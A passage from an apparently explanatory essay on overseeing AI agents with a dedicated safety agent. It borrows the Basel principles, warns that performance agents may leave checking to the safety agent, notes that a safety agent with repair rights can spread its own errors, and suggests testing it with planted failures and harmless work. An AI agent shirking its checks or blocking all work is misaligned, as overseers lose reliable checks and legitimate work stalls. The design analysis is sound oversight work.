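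To prevent this, the Basel principles make business units responsible for the risks they take and warn against relying only on the risk function's monitoring. A company could similarly keep safety in its performance agents' instructions and count the problems they find before the safety agent sees the work. If that number falls while the safety agent finds more, the performance agents may be leaving the checking to the safety agent.

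### A safety agent that is wrong

The more power a safety agent has, the more damage its mistakes can do. Others can reject bad advice from an adviser with a blind spot, but an agent with a repair right can put the same error into every file it edits. Using several models helps less than one might expect. Research by Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, found that when two models both answer a question wrongly, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

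This is a reason to keep overrides possible and repairs easy to reverse, even though both give the performance side a way to resist. It is also a reason to test the safety agent regularly. Reid and colleagues recommend secretly adding known failures to the work that human reviewers see and counting how many the reviewers catch. A company could test a safety agent the same way, but it should also add work known to be harmless, because an agent that blocked everything would catch every failure.
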